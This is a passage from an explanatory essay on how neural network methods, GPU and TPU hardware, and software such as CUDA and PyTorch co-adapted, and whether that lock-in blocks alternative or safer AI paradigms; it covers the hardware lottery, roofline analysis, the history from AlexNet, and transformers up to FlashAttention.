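# Hardware and software co-adaptation as a barrier to switching AI paradigms

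## How AI methods, chips and software depend on one another

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and they run on chips whose main strength is multiplying grids of numbers. Over time, chip designers added circuits for the operations that neural networks use most, programmers tuned their software to those circuits, and researchers came to favour networks that ran well on those chips with that software. Methods, chips and software each changed repeatedly to suit the others, a process called co-adaptation. It may have left other kinds of AI unable to compete, including some that would do better with the same support. It is unclear whether they would still be unable to compete if capable AI designed them and the software and chips they need.

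Much of the interest in the question comes from AI safety. Nobody can tell why a large neural network behaves as it does by reading the billions of numbers inside it, and some researchers hope that advanced AI could replace such networks with systems that people can understand or verify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that AI should discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code, with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets a specification. They expected that powerful deployed systems of this kind "will generally not be neural networks" and would run just as fast, because many other kinds of parallel program can run efficiently on the servers that now run AI. If they are wrong about the speed, the safer system would be slower and more expensive than the neural network it is meant to replace, and competing companies might well not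 adopt it.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. To get a single output, the computer multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which form a grid (a matrix), and one pass through it takes about a million multiplications and a million additions. A simple function then adjusts each of the 1,000 outputs, for instance by setting negative values to zero, which takes only about 1,000 operations. Doubling the number of both inputs and outputs quadruples the multiplications and additions but only doubles the work of adjusting the outputs.

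In practice, computers push many inputs through a layer at once. The stacked inputs form a second grid, which the computer multiplies by the first. This is dense matrix multiplication, called "dense" because the calculation uses every entry. For B inputs of D numbers each, and F outputs per input, it takes about 2 × B × D × F operations. *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

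The transformer, the design behind current language models, follows this pattern. It works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention, which lets one token draw on others, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, as do the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Training adds two more matrix multiplications for each one in the original pass. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and finding that direction takes one multiplication to trace the error back to the layer's inputs and another to trace it to the weights. Matrix multiplication also dominates when a finished model generates text, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), although the computer then often multiplies a matrix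 by a single list of numbers.

A step's share of a model's operations can differ greatly from its share of the running time. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured both for one layer of BERT, an early transformer, during training on Nvidia chips of the time. Matrix multiplication made up 99.80% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. Small steps that process each number separately made up 0.03% of the operations but took 13.5% of the time, several hundred times longer per operation than matrix multiplication. The arithmetic in these steps is trivial, and the chip spends most of the time moving data to and from memory. Chips have changed since 2020, but when comparing methods, the number of operations is still a poor guide to speed unless one knows which operations they are.

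### From a line of code to the chip

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, has relatively few cores, each of which can follow complicated instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs for graphics, but they also suit matrix multiplication, because it splits into many small, independent sums.

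Newer GPUs also contain matrix units, circuits that only multiply small matrices. Nvidia calls its version tensor cores. More general arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, do the remaining work, such as setting negative values to zero or adding up a column. Matrix units are now so important that *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) defines a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. Google designed its TPU for neural networks from the start, and How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes it in almost the same way. Both GPUs and TPUs are accelerators, chips that run a narrow class of computation quickly.

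An accelerator needs a program, called a kernel, for each operation. A good matrix multiplication kernel splits the two matrices into tiles, copies the tiles into a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits, and fetches the next tiles while the matrix units work on the current ones. The best tile sizes and timings depend on the chip, so programmers usually tune a kernel to one chip or one family of chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, and it includes libraries of finished ones. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has a similar platform called ROCm.

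Few AI researchers write kernels themselves. They describe their models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which calls kernels on their behalf. Carmody (2025), in *PyTorch model(x) to GPU*, traced what happens when a researcher writes the line `torch.matmul(A, B)`, which multiplies two matrices:

1. PyTorch passes the request from Python, which is too slow for heavy arithmetic, to a library in the faster language C++. This library checks that the shapes of A and B match and reserves memory for the result.
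2. PyTorch's dispatcher selects the code to run. ezyang (2020), in *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*, calls it "a glorified if statement". It goes by the type of chip, the number format and the layout of the data, and it also determines whether PyTorch must keep a record for gradient descent.
3. If the matrices sit on an Nvidia GPU, the selected code calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of kernels for linear algebra, and cuBLAS launches a matrix multiplication kernel.
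4. Nvidia's driver turns the launch into binary commands and sends them to the GPU, which spreads the work over thousands of parallel threads.

Different generations of Nvidia GPUs can have different instruction sets, so machine code for one may not run on another. Nvidia therefore defined PTX, an instruction set for a hypothetical processor. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that a program can include machine code for several GPUs along with a PTX version, which the software can translate for chips that did not exist when the program was written. Customers can therefore keep using their old CUDA code on new GPUs, as long as they buy those GPUs from Nvidia.

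Someone had to write each link in this chain for a specific operation and kind of device. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a minor function, which adds numbers stored as logarithms, through more than 20 intermediate steps. PyTorch's configuration file lists three kinds of device for that function alone. A researcher whose method needs an operation that PyTorch lacks can build it from existing ones, but this tends to require many small kernels, with data moving to and from memory between them. Or the researcher can write a new kernel, usually with a second one for training, and repeat the work for each type of chip.

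### What counts as a change of paradigm

A paradigm is a basic way of building AI. Paradigms differ in what the system computes and in whether it learned to do so from data or follows rules that someone wrote. The dominant paradigm today is the large transformer-based network, trained by gradient descent on GPUs and similar chips. Alternatives differ from it to varying degrees.

| Grade | Example | What may need rebuilding |
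|---|---|---|
| Same method on another vendor's chip | A transformer moved from Nvidia to AMD | Kernels and libraries |
| New architecture, trained the same way | A transformer with most of its weights at zero | Kernels, perhaps circuits |
| New learning method | A network that learns without tracing errors back through all its layers | Kernels, training software, perhaps circuits |
| Non-neural system | A learner built on logical rules, or a verified program | Possibly all of it |

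Switching to another vendor's chip does not change the AI paradigm, but it belongs on the scale because it shows how much of the barrier comes from software when nothing else changes.

Weight-sparse transformers, which are motivated by safety, are a good example of a new architecture that keeps the old training method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand differed from zero. On simple programming tasks, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network of equal quality, and in some cases small enough for a person to follow in full. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same capability.

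New learning methods depart further from existing tools, because frameworks have gradient descent built into them. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, notes that neural networks learn through global updates, whereas brains rely on local ones that neuroscientists do not yet understand well. Systems without neural networks depart furthest. Tsetlin machines, for example, learn rules built from logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. *FastOmniTMAE* (2026) describes a CUDA version of one whose speed was limited compared with deep learning, even on Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip, because much of the hardware was idle.

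The barrier may differ at each grade, but it does not necessarily rise steadily from one to the next. A non-neural method that can be expressed as matrix multiplication could face a lower barrier than a new kind of neural network that is hard to express that way.

### The hardware lottery and the argument in four steps

Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which one line of research beats its rivals because it suits the chips and programming tools of the day, rather than because of its merits. Her main historical example is neural networks, which went decades without suitable chips. An idea that won this way may still have been better than its rivals, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

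When one applies the idea to the present, and to alternatives that an AI might design, the argument has four steps:

1. Current chips and software run dense matrix multiplication far more cheaply than other operations.
2. Methods that need other operations therefore look worse than they are and attract less work.
3. Rebuilding chips and software for them costs more than their early advantage repays.
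4. An AI that designs the method does not remove that cost.

The evidence for step 1 is strong. According to figures that Gao and colleagues cite, the H100's matrix units offer about 16 times the arithmetic speed of the rest of the chip combined. Software adds to this advantage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, attributes the dominance of GPUs within the survey to reasons "as much ecosystem as architecture".

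Hooker expected chips to catch up with sparse networks because most researchers agreed that sparsity was useful. Nvidia did add support, but only for a restricted pattern (two zeros in every group of four weights) that can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues generally got less than that. They also argue that a chip designed for networks with zeros in any position would still fall short of one designed for dense networks, because the wiring that carries each weight to its own arithmetic circuit takes up space. If so, part of the disadvantage comes from the method itself rather than from the history of chip design, and no change of hardware would remove it.

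Step 2 depends on a feedback loop. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that nobody uses a different kind of hardware because it lacks support, and "it's not supported because no one's using it". *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how a model that trains efficiently benefits from the loop, attracting larger implementations, better tools and more investment until its prevalence starts to look inevitable. It also cautions that none of this proves the alternatives are superior.

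Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg themselves set out a respectable case that deep learning deserved to win. They draw on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that the methods that make best use of growing computing power eventually prevail. Neural networks have done so for over a decade, and a field that concentrates on one kind of machine improves that machine faster. But the computing power that grew was largely power to multiply matrices, so the success of neural networks does not show how a different method would have done with chips designed for it. It also gives no reason to think that a strong rival exists.

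Step 3 depends on the money and time needed to develop a new chip. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate of $30 million to $80 million and two to three years, and adds that a chip is only worth the investment if it will be used for more than three years. Slides from Stanford CS149 (2025) put the cost of a fully specialised chip at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Writing new kernels for existing chips costs far less, so step 3 applies less strongly to methods that need only new software.

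Economists call the situation in step 3 lock-in, a state in which switching to an alternative costs more than any single actor would gain, even if the alternative would be better once established. W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it (increasing returns), small early events can decide which technology wins, and the winner can be the worse one. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that convincing examples are rare, since anyone who can see a much better alternative stands to profit by organising the switch. The same objection applies to AI, because if a method's advantage is large and visible enough, its developers should be able to raise the money for chips designed for it.

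Step 4 is the least settled. A paradigm invented by an AI would start out with no kernels or chips built for it, just like one invented by a person. But much of the cost of building them is skilled labour, and an AI able to invent a paradigm could presumably also write kernels and lay out circuits. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest something similar, with AI searching for algorithms and chip designs that suit each other. Switching could still be slow, because manufacturing chips takes time and money, whoever designs them, and the same AI could also cheaply improve the kernels and chips of the existing paradigm.

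### Comparing running times

One formula makes it possible to compare a method with the incumbent:

running time = operations needed / (peak speed × fraction of peak used)

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform, but real programs fall short of it. How To Scale Your Model puts the practical ceiling for Nvidia's recent chips at 80% to 85% of their claimed peak. The fraction is much lower when the chip has to wait for data from memory or the arithmetic cannot use the matrix units.

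Suppose the incumbent method needs 1,000 trillion operations for a task, on a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion per second. If it uses 80% of that peak, it finishes in 1.25 seconds. A rival method needs only 200 trillion operations for the same result but runs them 50 times more slowly, at 1.6% of the peak. It takes 12.5 seconds, 10 times as long, despite needing one-fifth as many operations.

The factor of 5 is the rival's algorithmic advantage and the factor of 50 is its hardware penalty. Dividing the penalty by the advantage gives the ratio of running times, so the rival runs as fast as the incumbent only when the two factors are equal. On an H100, a method that cannot use the matrix units would need about 16 times fewer operations than the incumbent to match its speed, even with equally good kernels. The formula leaves out the price of the chip and the cost of writing the software, either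 of which can decide a close comparison.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that a trained network is only one parallel program among many. On that view, a verified program's algorithmic advantage would be at least as large as its hardware penalty. This is surely true for some tasks. For example, an ordinary program can multiply two long numbers in a tiny fraction of the operations a language model would need. For translation or conversation, there is no such program to measure, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves observed that learned systems outperform anything people know how to code for these tasks.

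## Neural networks before graphics processors

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the methods that later made neural networks successful, but the networks remained a minority interest for another two decades. Hooker blames this largely on a lack of suitable hardware. The case can support the weak claim that unsuitable hardware delays the adoption of good ideas, or the much stronger claim that it can prevent their adoption permanently.

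### Neural networks and symbolic AI in the 1980s

Backpropagation adjusts a neural network's weights by tracing errors back through its layers. According to Hooker, researchers invented it in 1963 and reinvented it twice, the second time in the 1980s. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image, date from 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes.

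Early neural networks ran on CPUs, which were slow at matrix multiplication. A CPU of the time carried out instructions more or less one after another, and every number had to pass through a single channel between the processor and memory. With a large network, the processor spent much of its time waiting for data. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s that already argued neural networks would need hardware able to do many calculations at once.

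From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, which stored knowledge as facts and if-then rules and drew conclusions by applying the rules. Ordinary CPUs could do this reasonably well, and the programming languages Lisp and Prolog suited it. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, workstations with circuits designed to run Lisp programs quickly. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long in large part because it fitted the available languages and machines so easily. Neural network researchers mostly had to write their own software in low-level languages. According to Hooker, better tools arrived only in the 2000s, with Lush and then Torch, an ancestor of PyTorch.

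The programming language was probably the smaller of the two barriers. LeCun's group programmed its 1989 network in Lisp, with a simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou had written the year before. Lush, a later version of that simulator, is a dialect of Lisp.

Symbolic AI also shows that good hardware and software do not guarantee success. It had its own languages, dedicated machines and most of the researchers. But the market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well, and symbolic AI later lost its lead to methods that learn from data. Lisp machines were a small business, however, with far less investment behind them than neural networks have today.

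### Early neural hardware

Engineers tried to build chips for neural networks. Intel introduced one of the first commercial ones around 1989. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 connections, according to WikiChip's *ETANN*, whereas LeCun's postcode network had about 1,000 neurons. Other designers linked their processors in rings or grids, and some tried optical circuits, according to a retrospective from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. No common software developed because there were so many designs.

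The engineer Mark Holler described the trade-off in 1990. General-purpose computers were cheap and easy to reprogram. A circuit built for one complicated function would be faster, but it would sit idle whenever the computer had to do anything else. Such a chip therefore needed enough buyers who wanted that one function. Hooker argues that neural chips never had enough buyers, and that each new version required expensive custom manufacturing. Thinking Machines, which made a highly parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out.

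CPUs were also improving so fast that specialised chips had little time to earn back their cost. Suppose CPUs double in speed every two years, and a team starts designing a neural chip that would be 10 times as fast as today's CPU. CPUs catch up in less than seven years. If the chip takes two to three years to develop, its makers have about four years to sell it, and its advantage shrinks during that time. Most customers could wait for faster CPUs instead. This is an example of step 3 of the argument, since the chip might have been useful but no company could expect to profit from it.

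### Chips made for video games

The hardware that neural networks needed came from the games industry. To draw a scene, a computer must calculate the colours of a huge number of pixels, most of them independently, so GPUs do many calculations at once. Because gamers bought GPUs in large numbers, neural network researchers could get a highly parallel chip without paying for its development.

At first, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for anything but graphics had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. Researchers ran small neural networks this way from about 2005, but the gains in speed were modest. This changed in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used CUDA in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) to test whether plain networks with many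 layers worked badly, as many researchers believed, or just needed more training.

"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" describes networks of the simplest kind, with no convolutions, trained by ordinary backpropagation. A GPU ran the training about 40 times as fast as a CPU. The largest network had 12 million weights and trained in 114.5 hours, instead of the roughly six months a CPU would have needed. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it misread 0.35% of the test images, while the best previous result was 0.39%, from a more complicated method. The only other technique was to add training images made by rotating, stretching and distorting the original digits.

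This result is good evidence for Hooker's argument, because a decades-old learning method beat newer and more complicated ones once it had enough computing power. However, recognizing handwritten digits is an easy problem, and most of the field took notice only when a network won on a harder one.

In 2012, a convolutional neural network now known as AlexNet won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Training took five to six days on two GPUs sold for gaming. Each entry was allowed five guesses per image, and AlexNet's guesses didn't include the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a year or two, most computer vision researchers had switched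 to neural networks.

### From 16,000 CPU cores to 12 GPUs

Hooker illustrates the effect of GPUs with two other experiments. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network at Google on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. One of its neurons came to respond to human faces and another to cats. The experiment was presented at a conference in 2012, and a year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated it on GPUs.

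| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores |
| Weights | About 1 billion | About 1.8 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days |
| Accuracy of best face neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% |

Hooker incorrectly writes that the second team needed "only two CPU cores and four GPUs". Each of the three servers had four GPUs and two four-core processors, so Hooker's figures seem to describe a single server, with processors mistaken for cores. The two systems still differed greatly in cost, which The Register (2013) put at around $1 million for Google's equipment and around $20,000 for the GPU system.

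The chips account for only part of this difference. If one GPU is as fast as 40 CPUs, as Cireşan and colleagues measured, then 12 GPUs can replace about 500 CPUs, far fewer than Google used. Newer GPUs explain some of the gap. Faster connections between machines probably explain much of the rest, since Google had to split each copy of its network across 169 computers. Google had just trained such a network on CPUs, but doing so was too expensive for nearly everyone else.

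Coates and colleagues also had to change the network to make it run well on GPUs. In Google's version, each neuron took input from its own small patch of the image, so nearly all the entries in the weight matrix were zero. The team's first kernel reached about 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of more than 1,000 billion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks whose neurons all shared the same patch, which turned the work into many small dense matrix multiplications. The new kernels ran at 700 to 890 billion operations per second. So researchers were already redesigning networks to suit GPUs in 2013, before GPUs had circuits made for neural networks.

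### Other explanations for the delay

In 1989, neural networks lacked labelled data as well as hardware. In a prologue added to their paper in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue, they called ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest, "the essential missing ingredient". Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet in 2007, against the advice of colleagues who doubted that algorithms would benefit from so many images. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li recalled, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

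LeCun, who lived through the whole period, writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software "greatly influenced" progress in neural networks. According to a 2020 summary of the paper, his reasons for their decline in the mid-1990s include both slow computers and the small number of applications that justified collecting large labelled datasets. Nvidia has an obvious interest in crediting hardware, but its chief scientist, Bill Dally, also mentioned large labelled datasets when he told a 2019 conference that hardware had enabled deep learning, as MIT Technology Review reported in *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019).

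Hooker could fairly reply that data and hardware are hard to separate, since there was little reason to label a million photographs when no affordable computer could learn from them. But ImageNet also needed two things that better chips in 1990 would not have produced: millions of photographs that people had posted online, and a website, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where thousands of people would label them for small payments.

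Some training techniques were missing too. AlexNet's neurons used a simple function that sets negative values to zero. In a test, a smaller network using this function reached a given training error six times faster than one using the older, S-shaped function. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples. Faster hardware arguably makes such techniques easier to find, because researchers find them by trial and error, and a trial that takes a week is far more practical than one that takes a year. Cireşan and colleagues also managed without either technique. But computing power alone was not enough. When Coates and colleagues enlarged their network to 11 billion weights, its best face neuron got slightly worse, scoring 86.5%, and its best cat neuron fell from 73.0% to 69.4%, compared with 64.7% for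 guessing.

The most serious objection to Hooker's account is that AlexNet would have taken too long to train in 1989 on any chip. LeCun's postcode network needed about 64,000 multiplications per image. Its training went through 7,291 images 23 times and took three days on a Sun workstation. Judging by its layer sizes, AlexNet needed about 720 million multiplications per image, and its training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. That is roughly 7 million times as much arithmetic, which would have taken the same workstation 60,000 years and a chip 40 times as fast 1,500 years.

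Part of the wait was for computing in general to become cheaper, and part was for the right kind of chip. The second part can be estimated from how long CPUs would have taken to become 40 times faster. Cireşan and colleagues write that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, which implies five to eight years. Hooker gives a slower rate for microprocessors, about 1,000-fold from 1980 to 2010, which implies 16 years. On these rough numbers, the wrong kind of chip could account for between a quarter and four-fifths of a two-decade delay.

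### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a similar history without a hardware lottery. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and general methods that can use far more computation eventually overtake these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Neural networks fit this pattern well, since they lost to hand-designed vision systems while computing was expensive and overtook them when it became cheap. If this explanation is complete, neural networks succeeded on their merits, and their delay was not an accident of chip design.

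Much of this is compatible with Hooker's account, since Sutton also thinks that methods can't succeed until suitable hardware exists. They differ on whether the kind of hardware matters. Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that keeps getting cheaper, but one of his own examples shows that the kind can matter. The search program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 ran, as he notes, on "special hardware and software".

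Sutton's evidence also comes from cases where methods that learn or search competed with methods that rely on human knowledge. It explains why learning beat hand-written rules, but is much less useful for explaining why one kind of learning beat another. A learning method that never had a suitable chip would not appear among his examples.

Sutton's assumption was roughly right until about 2007. CPUs were getting faster at nearly everything, so a neglected method ran faster every year even if nobody designed anything for it. Since then, the largest gains have been in parallel arithmetic, and more recently in matrix multiplication in particular. The bitter lesson is therefore more useful for explaining why neural networks won than for predicting whether anything could now replace them.

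### Delay or permanent exclusion

The history clearly supports the weak claim that unsuitable hardware held neural networks back, probably by years, although missing data and the general cost of computing also played a part. Hooker's oldest example, Charles Babbage's analytical engine, involved a much longer delay. Babbage designed this programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough, and others rediscovered his main ideas a century later.

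Both ideas eventually succeeded, so neither case supports the strong claim. They don't refute it either, because an idea that hardware had permanently excluded would look like any other failed idea, and nobody would include it in a history of delayed successes.

This history is only partly reassuring, because the attempts to build hardware for neural networks mostly failed and the chip that succeeded was developed for video games. A new method could be as lucky if its main operations are also useful in some other large market. Otherwise somebody has to pay for the chip, and waiting for faster CPUs is no longer much of an alternative because their progress has slowed. In 1989, the rivals of neural networks ran mostly on general-purpose CPUs, which weren't designed for any particular kind of AI. Today, a new method has to compete with neural networks running on chips designed for them, and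 the companies that sell those chips earn enough from them to keep improving them.

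## The transformer and the GPU

Since AlexNet's success in 2012, Nvidia has rebuilt its GPUs around neural networks, and researchers have adjusted their networks to suit each new GPU. Most of this adjustment has centred on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers and GPUs now fit each other so well that methods needing other operations are at a large disadvantage on current hardware. How far this supports the hardware lottery argument depends on whether chip designers could just as easily have favoured something else.

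### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Most of a model's numbers sit in memory chips beside the processor, which cannot use a number until it arrives. Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from this memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate speed. It assumes that a chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so that the slower of the two sets the pace. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, give the formula:

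running time = max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, has a peak speed of 17.5 petaFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, or 17,500 trillion operations per second. In July 2026 Nvidia gave its memory bandwidth as up to 22 terabytes per second. At those rates, the GPU can do about 795 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte to or from memory. A program that does fewer operations per byte spends part of its time waiting for memory.

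Adding two matrices falls far short of the GPU's peak speed. Each addition moves three numbers, two inputs and one output, and an 8-bit number takes up one byte, so the arithmetic intensity is one-third of an operation per byte. At 22 terabytes per second, the memory can support about 7.3 trillion additions per second, or 0.04% of the peak.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. The chip needs to move only 3n² bytes if it fetches each number once and keeps it nearby until it is no longer needed. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2n/3 operations per byte, which rises with matrix size and passes 795 when n is about 1,200.

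| Operation on 8-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Highest speed on Rubin (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two matrices | 0.33 | 7.3 | 0.04% |
| Multiplying a large matrix by one list of numbers | 2 | 44 | 0.25% |
| Multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by 64 lists | 126 | 2,800 | 16% |
| Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 5,500 | 17,500 | 100% |

Real kernels fall somewhat short of these upper limits. The memory may also be slower than planned. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that suppliers were struggling to reach 22 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2. The lower bandwidth raises the threshold from 795 to 911 operations per byte and makes addition even slower.

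Transformers do not always run near the top of this range. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that training and reading a prompt both push many tokens through the same weights at once, which is large matrix multiplication. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time and reads every weight for each one, as in the second row of the table. Companies get around this by batching many users' requests together. Each extra user adds two operations per byte, so it takes about 400 users to keep Rubin's matrix units busy. Even then, the chip must read each user's stored conversation separately, and batching does not speed that up.

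### Matrix units and number formats

Scientific computing drove the design of Nvidia's early computing chips, according to The Next Platform, and deep learning took over in 2016 and 2017. Nvidia introduced its first matrix units in 2017 with its Volta generation of GPUs. The units gave Volta 12 times the peak speed of the previous generation, according to *Modern Tensor Cores* (Wang, 2026).

Nvidia added tensor cores mainly to save energy. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), drawing on a talk by Nvidia's Bill Dally, reports that issuing an instruction on a GPU takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the 16-bit multiplication and addition it requests take only 1.5. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices spreads the same kind of overhead over hundreds of calculations. Nvidia added the units only a few months before the Volta design was final,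 which suggests that a chip company can change direction quickly when it sees a market.

Later generations multiplied larger blocks at a time:

| Generation | Year | 16-bit matrix operations per core per clock cycle | Largest block of results per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 2017 | 1,024 | 8 × 8 |
| Ampere | 2020 | 2,048 | 16 × 8 |
| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | 4,096 | 64 × 256 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | 8,192 | 128 × 256 |

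Larger blocks, like larger matrices, improve efficiency because the chip uses each number more often before replacing it. They also make the hardware less flexible. Patel and Chen point out that small matrices leave part of a large matrix unit idle.

Nvidia also kept adding shorter number formats, from 16 bits in Volta to 4 bits in Blackwell. Shorter numbers need less memory traffic and smaller multiplier circuits. Rubin's peak is 4 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Neural networks can use these formats because small rounding errors in millions of weights hardly affect the output. Most programs that need exact answers cannot use them, even if their operations otherwise suit the chip.

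The rest of the chip has improved much more slowly. Rubin's general arithmetic units perform 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its matrix units are 31 times as fast at 16 bits and 135 times as fast at 8 bits, whereas on the H100 the 16-bit ratio was about 16. In the four years between the two chips, 8-bit matrix multiplication became about nine times as fast and general 32-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. Memory bandwidth grew about sixfold, largely because transformers need it to generate text. So methods limited mainly by memory bandwidth have kept up with transformers better than methods that need a lot of general arithmetic.

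Hardware support alone does not bring a method into use. The Turing generation of 2018 could multiply 4-bit integers, but Patel and Chen write that methods for running language models with them arrived only four years later. By then Nvidia had dropped the format from its main matrix instruction. Ampere added support for a restricted pattern of zeros among the weights, but Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, say that "nobody used it" because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. Rubin applies the same pattern to numbers that the model computes as it runs, which needs no retraining. Nvidia has not published how much this reduces accuracy.

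### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary after each one. The summary after token 500 depends on the summary after token 499, so the computer has to go through the text in order, even in training, when it already has the whole text.

A transformer has no running summary. Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so in training it can process all the tokens at once. With a training batch of 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each, a recurrent network multiplies its weights by 32 lists of numbers, 1,000 times in a row, while a transformer multiplies its weights by 32,000 lists at once. The number of operations is about the same, but the recurrent network does only 64 operations for each byte of weights it loads, which on Rubin would limit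 it to 8% of peak speed. Larger batches would help, as would a network small enough for its weights to stay on the chip.

In exchange, the transformer does more arithmetic. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons, while a recurrent network's work only doubles. In the running-time formula, recurrent networks had an algorithmic advantage on long texts, but their hardware penalty outweighed it. Hardware was not the only reason for the switch, since recurrent networks also had other weaknesses, such as losing information from the beginning of a long text.

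The first transformers were trained on Nvidia's P100, the last of its data-centre GPUs without matrix units, so those units cannot explain the architecture's invention. The models needed only a chip that could do many calculations in parallel. The advantage of parallelism largely disappears when a transformer generates text, because it must then produce one token at a time, as a recurrent network does. This is one reason researchers keep returning to designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

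### FlashAttention

Attention was a poor fit for GPUs at first, even though it is mostly matrix multiplication. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model then multiplies these weights by the values.

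Older software ran these steps as separate kernels, each writing its result to memory for the next to read. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the grid of scores has 67 million entries. At two bytes each, they take up 134 megabytes, while the queries, keys, values and output together take up about 8 megabytes. With lists of 128 numbers, this version of attention does at most 64 operations per byte, however long the text is, which is below Rubin's threshold of about 180 for 16-bit numbers.

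In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which never writes the grid of scores to memory. It holds a group of queries in the chip's fast memory and goes through the keys and values in blocks. The difficulty is that softmax needs the total for a whole row, and the kernel only sees part of the row at a time. FlashAttention solves this by correcting its earlier work as it goes:

1. It multiplies the queries by one block of keys to get a tile of scores.
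2. If the tile contains a new highest score for a row, it scales down that row's running total and running output to match. (Subtracting the highest score from all the others keeps the exponentials from becoming too large.)
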